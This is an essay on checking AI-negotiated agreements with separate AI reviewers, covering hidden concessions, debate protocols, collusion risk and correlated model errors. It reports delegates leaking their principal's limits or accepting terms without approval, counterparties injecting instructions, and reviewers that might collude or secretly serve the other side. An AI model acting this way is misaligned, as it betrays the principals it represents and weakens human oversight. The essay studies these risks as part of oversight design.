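# Checking AI-negotiated deals with separate AI reviewers

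## What a reviewer of an AI-negotiated deal has to catch

An AI-negotiated deal is an agreement whose terms an AI system has worked out on someone else's behalf. The system is the delegate, and the person, group or state it works for is the principal. The other side is the counterparty, which often has a delegate of its own. Companies already sell modest versions of this service. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, mention Pine AI, which handles bill negotiations and customer-service complaints by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. In most uses of a language model, the only human in the conversation is the user the model serves. A delegate talks to someone else, and Li and Shi describe a pull between loyalty to the absent principal and helpfulness to the counterparty in the conversation.

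Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, expects much larger uses. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that near-term AI could make complex negotiations among many parties far more tractable, partly because it can process huge amounts of data quickly. The resulting agreement may also be too long for the principal to read with care. One proposal is therefore to add a reviewer, an AI system separate from the delegate that examines the draft for the principal before anyone signs. The reviewer mainly looks for hidden concessions, which are terms, omissions or interactions of terms through which the principal loses something they would not knowingly have given up.

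### Three arrangements

A principal can employ several delegates whose models come from different companies or laboratories. They bargain side by side, or one bargains while the others follow along, and all of them must accept the draft before it goes forward. A hidden concession gets through only if every delegate misses it, which would be rare if their errors were independent. Each delegate has access to the principal's aims and the history of the talks, but has also been exposed to the counterparty's arguments.

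A dedicated reviewer searches the draft for hidden concessions and does no bargaining. It can do this several times while the terms are still open. *RCBSF* (2026), a system that revises contracts automatically, includes a reviewer of this type. After each revision, an auditing agent inspects the contract clause by clause and assigns the problems it finds to weighted risk categories. The drafting agent uses the auditor's report to write the next version.

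The last check before signing comes when the wording is final. A system that took no part in the talks reads the whole agreement, preferably in a new session that contains the draft but none of the conversation behind it. It then passes the deal, stops it or refers it to a human. This can catch changes that slipped in after earlier reviews, but an objection this late reopens terms that both sides thought they had settled.

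A principal can use all of these together. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how to hand tasks to AI agents, describes similar options for work of any kind. Whoever handed over the task can inspect the result directly, or send it to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel of adjudicators.

### An equal split that comes out 35 to 65

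Suppose two communities with different values, A and B, want to divide distant resources that neither can reach yet, such as other star systems. Writers on the long-run future put some hope in deals between such groups. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, gives the example of environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth, the utilitarians could have the distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want. A and B have a harder problem because both want the distant resources. They agree to split them equally.

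The main clause of their agreement divides all "developable" resources 50/50. An annex leaves it to a technical committee to determine which resources are developable, and B controls the committee. Another clause, many pages away, assigns everything outside the main division to B. If the committee excludes a share *x* of the total, then

A receives (1 − *x*)/2, and B receives (1 − *x*)/2 + *x* = (1 + *x*)/2.

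With 30% excluded, A gets 35% of the total and B gets 65%. Each additional percentage point excluded moves half a point from A to B, so at 60%, A gets 20% and B gets 80%.

Each clause looks harmless on its own, since somebody has to decide what is developable and somebody has to own the leftovers. The two provisions harm A only in combination. If the committee were neutral, the leftovers would be resources that really are of little use, and A would lose almost nothing by letting B have them. If the leftovers were split equally, A would get half of everything whatever the committee did. A reviewer that checks the draft one clause at a time could therefore pass the main clause, the annex and the leftovers clause, and miss that A loses 15 of the 50 points it thought it had secured.

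### Four ways a deal goes wrong

A principal can lose out through hidden terms, a poor price, the delegate giving away a secret, or a deal that serves wishes the principal does not have. A reviewer that reads only the deal's text can find hidden terms and sometimes a poor price, but it has almost no chance of detecting that the delegate disclosed a secret or misunderstood what the principal wanted.

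A deal can have perfectly clear terms and still give the principal a worse price than a better negotiator would have obtained. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with one another in every pairing over sales of vehicles, electronics and real estate. Stronger models got better prices in both roles, and the seller's model mattered more. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the selling model, compared with 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Some buying agents also exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Those models are now old, but the same problem arises whenever the two sides use systems of unequal ability. A reviewer that has only the draft has nothing to compare the price to. With market data and the principal's budget, it can flag an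 overpayment, but it can't identify the better price that a stronger negotiator would have reached.

A delegate that reveals its client's secret during a negotiation may leave no sign of the damage in the agreement. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports a test episode in which an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165 and added that the customer would file a formal complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. The deal closed at $145, a small gain of $5 over the offer. The transcript shows that the delegate revealed its client's limit and the other side offered exactly that amount. A reviewer that knows the limit could at least treat a price exactly at the limit as a warning sign.

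The evidence of a hidden term is in the document. A reviewer can find the 35/65 split by reading the main text together with its annexes and doing the sum. Even here, it needs the complete text, including any side agreements, and it may need an outside fact or two. For instance, the annex might name only the body that appoints the committee, so the reviewer would have to know that B runs that body.

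A reviewer also has to catch cases where the delegate misread its principal, because the draft may be flawless and still unwanted. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models, delegates traded employees' belongings, and one man's delegate bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read, and delegates then traded books for them. The delegates' rankings of the books matched their principals' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mostly because the delegates lacked information about people, rather than because they traded badly. A reviewer that works from the delegate's notes will inherit the same error and can correct it only with separate access to the principal.

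### Losses that principals do not notice

Project Deal also produced the best evidence that people fail to notice when their delegate does badly. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The delegates then traded on the company's internal messaging system, and no human could step in. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People exchanged the goods from only one of the all-Opus runs, which yielded 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

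Across 161 items that sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Instructions to haggle aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

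Afterwards the participants rated individual deals for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced. Deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku delegates 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. These people could compare the outcomes of all four runs, which an ordinary principal cannot do. The study was a pilot with volunteers and small sums, and the market was not especially adversarial. It tested whether people notice a poor price, and there is little reason to expect them to do better at noticing a clause that somebody wrote to escape attention.

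A change of model can also go unnoticed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two models from the same family and provider under identical negotiation rules and found dramatically different strategic behaviour. If an organisation upgrades the model behind its delegate without retesting, it could alter the incentives in every negotiation it conducts, and nothing in the protocol that carries the messages would show the change.

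Liu measured misconduct that a good-looking outcome can hide. In the benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an AI delegate negotiates for a simulated principal against a counterparty that follows a fixed script, in disputes over such things as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Seventeen open-weight models each went through 1,435 test scenarios. Together they reached 13,755 agreements, of which 48% involved at least one breach of duty, with rates ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. A breach meant that the delegate accepted terms worse than the principal's current limit, accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval, or revealed a sensitive fact, a bargaining weakness or the limit itself. These figures don't cover hidden terms, because the parties bargained over amounts and had no long contract to hide them in.

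The mix of breaches matters more to a reviewer than the total. In 16 of the 17 models, the delegate told the counterparty the limit more often than it broke the limit, so a reviewer who only checked the final amount against the principal's instructions would approve many of these deals. Leaks still led to worse deals for the principal. Liu reran the scenarios for two models with one added sentence that stated the limit. Where both versions ended in agreement and the original contained no leak, the principal's gain fell by 0.30 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best achievable. The counterparty's most damaging verbal tactic was planting an instruction in its message, which raised the breach rate by 16 points. False deadlines and invented legal caps barely changed the rate.

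The exact rates do not apply to every delegate. The scripted counterparty exploits a leak more aggressively than current models do. The delegates also had at most 120 billion parameters and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so frontier systems may well behave better.

### Deals that nobody can undo

A customer can recover from some bad deals, for example by disputing a refund or reselling a bicycle. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by reversibility, meaning how far someone can undo the effects, and by verifiability, meaning how difficult and costly it is to check the result. If a reversible task fails, the system may reassign it automatically, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, the work should stop at once or go to a human. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the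 principal for new authority. In a negotiation, the natural place for a firebreak is the signature, because signed terms may be harder to change than drafts.

When a task is hard to verify, they propose splitting it until each part is small enough to check. This doesn't work well for the agreement between A and B, because every part passes and the loss comes from the combination. The same paper describes a version of this problem in its discussion of security, where an adversary can break a harmful aim into harmless-looking pieces and the harm may appear only when someone combines the results.

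A deal to divide distant resources is hard to verify and might be impossible to reverse, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why people might sign one early anyway. Some bargains work only while the outcome is unknown, just as nobody can insure a house that has already burned down. In the paper's main example, two great powers have equal chances of winning a decisive advantage in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both care about orders of magnitude, so that utility is logarithmic, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, while an equal split guarantees 5,000. Waiting for better reviewers could reduce or eliminate this benefit, because the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the uncertainty clears,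 and both powers would accept an equal split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

If that bargain included the trap from the annex, A would receive 3,500 units, which is still far better than the gamble. On those numbers, a principal that discovers the trap has reason to repair the annex and keep the deal. But the wording doesn't stop the committee from excluding more than 30%. B gains from every exclusion, and if the committee excludes more than 98%, A is worse off than if it had never signed.

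The damage would be hard to undo later. Forethought points out that people may no longer be able to earn back lost wealth by working. It cites the privatisation vouchers that the Russian government gave all citizens in the 1990s, which most sold almost immediately for trivial sums. Courts can release a party from a contract on grounds such as duress or mistake, but only in fairly extreme cases. Some of the enforcement methods that Forethought considers rely on AI systems designed to carry out the terms even against the interests of whoever built them. These methods would make matters worse for a deceived party, because the systems would enforce the annex as strictly as the equal split.

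Forethought proposes several guardrails, mainly for rash or ignorant signatories, and some would work better than others against a deliberate trap. A test of understanding would screen out people who do not grasp the stakes, but A could pass it by explaining the equal split it believes it has. A voiding clause could let an agreed future AI model cancel a deal that was ill-conceived given what was knowable at the time. A would have a fair claim because the 35/65 split was in the text, although someone would still have to distinguish an honest mistake from later regret. Expiry dates and staged renegotiation, with an initial term of perhaps 20 years, would limit how long the committee's decisions bind A, but would also give both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before the next round.

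Caps and floors depend less than other safeguards on anyone spotting a problem. If no one may stake more than 10% of an eventual claim, for example, the worst possible loss is limited whatever the contract contains. A floor on losses could be even more direct, since guaranteeing A at least 45% of all distant resources would make the annex harmless even if every reviewer had missed it. The guarantee would have to refer to the total, because the committee could also shrink a floor set at 45% of "developable" resources.

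## The case for relying on separate reviewers

A reviewer does not have to be better than the delegate to be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose that each system reading a draft has probability *p* of missing a given hidden concession. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one system's miss does not make the next system's miss any more likely. Then *n* systems all miss the concession with probability

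*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.2, a delegate working alone misses one concession in five. A delegate and one reviewer both miss a given concession with probability 0.2² = 0.04, or one time in 25, and a second reviewer lowers this to 0.2³ = 0.008, or one in 125. Using more systems can also make up for using weaker ones. Seven systems that each miss half of all concessions do about as well together as three that each miss a fifth, because 0.5⁷ is also roughly 0.008. This should appeal to a principal that can't get a stronger model than the counterparty's but can hire several different ones.

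### One clause is enough

The counterparty has to hide a concession from every reviewer, because any one of them can expose it by pointing to the clause. Planting more traps raises the chance that one gets through, but it also raises the chance that one is found, and the first discovery gives the principal a reason to distrust the rest of the text. If one system misses a given trap 20% of the time, two systems both miss it 4% of the time, and misses are independent from one trap to the next, then the chance that at least one of five traps gets past both systems is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Even a lone delegate, however, would miss all five only once in 3,125 drafts (0.2⁵).

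Confirming a flaw is also easier than finding it. Community A might never notice the trap in its 35/65 deal, but it can check the problem in minutes once somebody puts the annex next to the clause on leftovers. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) formalize this point in a procedure they call cross-examination. One side, Alice, writes out every step of a long computation. The other side, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *s* elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits: log₂ *s* to locate the step Bob disputes, one for the result Alice claims there and two for the inputs. For about a million operations that comes to 23 bits, and doubling the computation adds one more.

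The same trick works on a large total. Suppose an agreement lists A's share of each of 2²⁰ star systems, a little over a million, and somebody has misstated the sum. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a procedure in which one system states the total and the totals for two halves of the list, and a competing system says which half is false. If the total is false, at least one half must be false too. They repeat this on the false half until, after 20 rounds, one star system remains and the judge looks up A's share of it. The two competing systems then swap roles. The judge gets the right answer as long as either of them is honest, and doesn't need to know which one. According to the paper, a commercial application already uses an earlier protocol of this family to give competing agents a reason to tell the truth.

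These procedures need steps with a definite right answer, so they are better suited to checking a contract's sums and cross-references than to deciding whether a committee has too much discretion. The final step of that decision is still a matter of opinion for the judge.

### Many systems with narrow jobs

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, applies similar reasoning to systems far more capable than the people who use them. Drexler argues that people could get trustworthy answers through "checks and balances among multiple, diverse, untrustworthy but robustly non-cooperating AI systems". Drexler published a version of this argument in 2022 and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, but recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged its publication around 1990.

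Drexler divides a large task into jobs, much as a human organisation would. Some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and humans use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps while separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance. In a negotiation, delegates would propose terms, reviewers would look for flaws in them, and the principal would decide whether to sign. Another system could monitor the deal afterwards, for instance by tracking how much the committee in A's deal excludes each year.

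The AI systems might work together against the humans. Drexler lists conditions that make this easier: few participants, similar histories and aims, free communication, repeated dealings, shared knowledge of the situation and a plan that still works if one participant defects. A principal can avoid most of these conditions by hiring reviewers from several providers, giving them no way to communicate with one another and opening a new session for each draft. It can also investigate every objection, even if only one reviewer raises it, so that a conspiracy would have to include every reviewer. Drexler adds that people have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, since varied proposals and critics also produce better answers.

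I find this argument strongest against the claim that advanced systems will inevitably collude, which is its main target.

 It gives no estimate of how often a particular arrangement would fail, and how well real systems would resist collusion is a separate dispute.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Drexler leaves open how a human should decide when two capable systems disagree about a clause. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game for this. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

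The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than a full list of arguments for and against each place. Because strong opponents choose the line where they expect to win, a short exchange can stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments.

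Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how much this could widen the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the judge can answer the questions in NP. A two-move debate extends this to questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge approves?" A's problem has this form: is there a wording that leaves A with at least 45%, whatever the committee later decides?

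Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, and each debater can take one of the two. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has no human weaknesses.

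### The annex under attack

In a debate over the 35/65 deal, A's delegate could defend the draft and a reviewer could attack it. The delegate first commits to the claim that A receives half of all distant resources. The reviewer points out that the annex lets B's committee define "developable". The delegate answers that somebody has to decide, and that the committee will exclude only useless resources. The reviewer then points to the clause that gives B everything the committee excludes, and asks why B would want useless resources. The delegate might say that technical standards bind the committee. The reviewer challenges it to quote them, but the annex contains none. With 30% of the resources excluded, A receives half of the remaining 70%, which is 35% of the total.

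The judge has to read three provisions and do one small sum. It doesn't need to predict what the committee will do, because the delegate's claim fails if B is free to exclude anything of value. If the annex had contained strict standards, the attacker could have conceded. Irving and colleagues allow both players to argue for the same answer, so neither has to invent a flaw in a sound draft.

An experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" suggests why the delegate should commit to a figure first. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% if it didn't. Neither player could fake a pixel, just as neither side in a contract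 debate can fake the text in front of the judge.

### Debaters with limited time

Real systems can't search every possible argument, so later researchers have studied whether honesty still wins when computing power is limited. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited running time, but these cover a narrower class of problems. Outside that class, a dishonest debater may be able to make an argument too tangled for an honest opponent to feasibly refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) partly solve this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

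*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest protocol. Alice breaks her claim into supporting claims. Bob can then dispute one of them, or win by showing that a few small errors would overturn her case. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she relies on, he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of catching a false one. If she had said 50 out of 99, a single error would overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules don't allow such a narrow margin. Li and colleagues prove that under these rules honest play is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

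A single bad clause makes the claim "this draft contains no hidden concession" false. If one clause in a 400-clause draft is harmful, checking one clause at random will find it one time in 400. Debate can help a principal confirm a flaw that a reviewer has found, but the reviewer still has to do most of the searching.

Tests with recent models give the approach some support. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the answers were right. The judge saw either the answering model's defence alone or that defence plus comments from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. Macro-F1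 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers, while they rejected right ones about as often as before.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a principal may get most of the benefit from one reviewer that objects once and a judge that checks the objection. The study is weaker evidence about contracts, because it covered only five pairings and used tasks where a computer can verify the answer. In a contract, there may be no test that shows a clause is harmful.

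### What the case depends on

The case for relying on separate reviewers holds only if the AI systems make mistakes in different places, a reviewer can show the flaws it finds to someone else, the reviewers are loyal to the principal, and the principal acts on their objections.

Researchers can measure whether AI systems make different errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what their accuracy alone would predict. Two independent systems that each miss 20% of concessions should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Agreement above that level points to shared errors. If every system misses the same concessions, the joint miss rate stays at 20% however many reviewers the principal uses. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend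 to make more similar mistakes, which is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

A reviewer can show a flaw only with evidence that the judge can inspect. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. A reviewer may suspect that B controls the committee, but if B keeps the appointments secret, the judge can only weigh one system's claim against another's. An omission can also be harder to show than a bad clause, because the reviewer has to explain what a fair agreement would have included.

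A disloyal reviewer doesn't reduce the chance that a problem goes unnoticed. If three systems each independently miss a problem 20% of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³ = 0.8%. If one of them secretly serves B, the chance rises to 0.2² = 4%, but the principal still believes it has the protection of three. Loyalty matters less for confirming an objection, because the principal can read the clause itself.

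Finally, a correct objection helps only if the principal acts on it. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as an opinion instead of checking it. If a principal acts on a valid objection with probability *a*, the chance that a concession ends up in the signed deal is 1 − *a*(1 − *p*ⁿ). With *a* = 0.9 and three systems that each miss a fifth of concessions (*p* = 0.2, *n* = 3), that chance is about 10.7%, and adding reviewers cannot bring it below 10%.

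## The case that reviewers share the delegate's blind spots

The calculations behind separate review assume that the systems' errors are independent. Critics of AI oversight think this is usually false. The reviewers may come from several companies, but they learned from much the same text and by similar methods, and some clauses are hard for any reader. The reviewers are therefore likely to miss a concession that the delegate missed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, call such an extra reviewer nominal redundancy, because it gives the principal another system without adding protection.

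### What different providers still share

Language models from different companies all learn largely from public internet text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put the same questions about 300 writing systems to four families of models from different companies. All four erred in nearly the same directions and by nearly the same amounts. The paper attributes this to web text, which it describes as the only thing their training has in common. That claim is too strong, because the companies also use similar training methods, but the result shows that using a model from a different company does not guarantee different errors. In contracts, shared data would matter most for wording that looks routine. If agreements on the web often leave definitions to a technical committee, every model will learn to treat an annex that does this as ordinary.

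After this first stage, many models are trained further on human ratings of their answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that training on ratings may push models towards the same idea of a helpful answer, and also mentions shared data and similar architecture. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that this trend is stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. They also found that switching architectures might not be enough to make models more diverse.

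Shared training can also give models similar standards for judging quality. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that language models' ratings of school lesson transcripts agreed more with one another than with those of human experts. Deciding whether a committee has too much discretion takes a similar kind of judgement. If three reviewers all approve the annex, they may simply have learned the same notion of a reasonable contract.

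Companies also train models on other models' output, which is called distillation. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) studies AI systems that write, protect and attack software, and warns that models with a common "teacher" or common base weights can have nearly identical error profiles. An input designed to fool one may also fool the other. The principal may not know that the models are linked. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. According to Ghanem, choosing another vendor changes the training procedure but removes only some of the shared ancestry, and the training data still overlap.

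The principal can add to the problem by giving every system the same flawed instructions. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to one specification, and found that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were the major cause of the faults the programs shared. In one experiment with reactor software, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed few of the specification faults, though it had removed most of the others. Community A could repeat the mistake by telling its reviewers that the deal should split "developable" resources equally. Each reviewer would find that the draft matched the brief exactly and pass it.

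Finally, reviewers that had nothing in common with the delegate would still miss some concessions. Even a careful human could miss the 35/65 split, because no single clause reveals it.

### Why uneven difficulty breaks the calculation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the difficulty of inputs alone is enough to make separate programs fail together. They studied a method in which several teams write the same program without contact, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. Their model also applies to contracts if we treat AI systems as the programs and clauses that hide a concession as the inputs.

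Each such clause has a difficulty *θ*, the probability that a randomly chosen system misses it. Now choose two systems at random and give them the same clause. They have no contact, so on this particular clause their errors are independent, and both miss it with probability *θ* × *θ* = *θ*². Across all the clauses, the chance that both miss is the average of *θ*². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

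P(both miss) = mean of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*,

where *p* is the average miss rate. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every clause is equally hard. In every other case the independence formula, *p*², is too optimistic.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%. It is higher because both coins always face the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

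The gap can be much wider when a few clauses are very hard. Suppose that systems miss 90% of the clauses with probability 0.02 and the other 10% with probability 0.9. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 10.8%. Two systems both miss a clause with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%, seven times the 1.2% that independence predicts. More systems help only slowly:

| Number of systems | All miss, with uneven difficulty | All miss, if independent |
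|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 3.5% | below 0.0000001% |

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) offers an intuitive explanation. When one program fails on an unknown input, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the contract example, only 10% of the clauses are hard, but they make up 83% of those the delegate misses (0.09 ÷ 0.108). So although the reviewer's provider could truthfully advertise that it catches 89% of hidden concessions, it catches only 25% of those that got past the delegate, which are the ones the principal needs it for.

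Better systems can still miss the same clauses. If every system became perfect on the easy clauses, the average miss rate would fall to 9%, but two systems would still both miss 8.1% of clauses. Littlewood and colleagues work through a case in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, compared with 0.0034% if their failures were independent, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

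The contract figures are invented, and real drafts could produce fewer joint misses. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and five programs that decide by majority fail about 100 times less often than one. If their failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. The model shows that joint misses will exceed the independent level, but how far depends on whether there are clauses that nearly every system misses. Experiments have also found more joint failures than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of 27 separately written programs rejected independence, and in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI-written programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 predicted under independence.

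### Systems that find different clauses hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw all their systems from one pool, so a clause has the same difficulty for the delegate as for the reviewer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They consider programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If a clause has difficulty *θ*₁ for the delegate's type of system and *θ*₂ for the reviewer's, then

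P(both miss) = mean of *θ*₁ × *θ*₂ = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂.

The covariance is positive if the same clauses tend to be hard for both types. It is negative if the clauses that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case both miss the same clause less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose the reviewer has the same miss rates as the delegate, 0.9 on a hard tenth of the clauses and 0.02 on the rest, but finds a completely different tenth hard. Every clause is then easy for at least one of them. Both miss with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.39%, which is a third of the figure for independent systems and a twentieth of the 8.1% for systems with the same hard clauses, even though neither system is more accurate. If half of the delegate's hard clauses are also hard for the reviewer, joint misses rise to 4.3%. The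 pair does as well as independent systems only if no more than about one in ten of the delegate's hard clauses is also hard for the reviewer.

The best theoretical reply to the pessimists is that even a modest difference between the systems helps, because *θ*₁ × *θ*₂ is never more than the average of *θ*₁² and *θ*₂². If a pair of the first type would do as well as a pair of the second, one of each will do at least as well as either pair. Littlewood and colleagues therefore call the Eckhardt and Lee model the most pessimistic case, and doubt that any real pair is quite that bad. They add that a very different partner can still be a poor choice if it is much less reliable overall.

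They are also sceptical of negative correlation, the more hopeful end of the range. They write that it may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity", since nobody could justify assuming it in a real application. But Bishop reports a case from nuclear protection software in which one program's fault, when triggered, always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two were never wrong together. The equivalent in contract review would be to pair a trusting reviewer with one that objects to almost everything. They would rarely both pass a harmful clause, but the principal would get many false alarms.

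Littlewood and Miller show that two systems can have complementary weaknesses, but they give no reason to think that two current language models do. Shared data, methods and ancestry all raise the covariance. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), on groups of AI validators, concludes that designers should track how much of the vote could go to a single wrong answer rather than rely on the number of different providers.

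### Hard for everyone, or hard for language models

Two reviewers might both miss the same 8.1% of concessions because the clauses are hard for anyone, or because the reviewers had similar training. The miss rate would be the same in either case, but the principal should respond differently to each.

If a clause is hard for anyone to assess, a reviewer model from another provider will add little. The principal has to make the clause easier for every system. The principal can tell the reviewers who controls the committee, have a simple program calculate each side's share at different levels of exclusion, or insist that the definition of "developable" move from the annex into the main clause.

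If the clause is hard because models have learned to treat its wording as routine, more documents won't help the reviewers, who already have all the information they need. The principal needs a reviewer that didn't learn the same way, such as a model with unusual training, a human lawyer or a tool that doesn't learn from text. Ghanem argues that rule-based checkers and formal proofs avoid the blind spots of learned systems, but only for the types of fault they cover. For example, a program can add up the shares in A's deal but can't decide whether B's committee will act in good faith.

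Researchers find it hard to distinguish shared blind spots from hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed some questions to be harder than others, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the expected level. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot common to all the models would look just like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation shrank to noise, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

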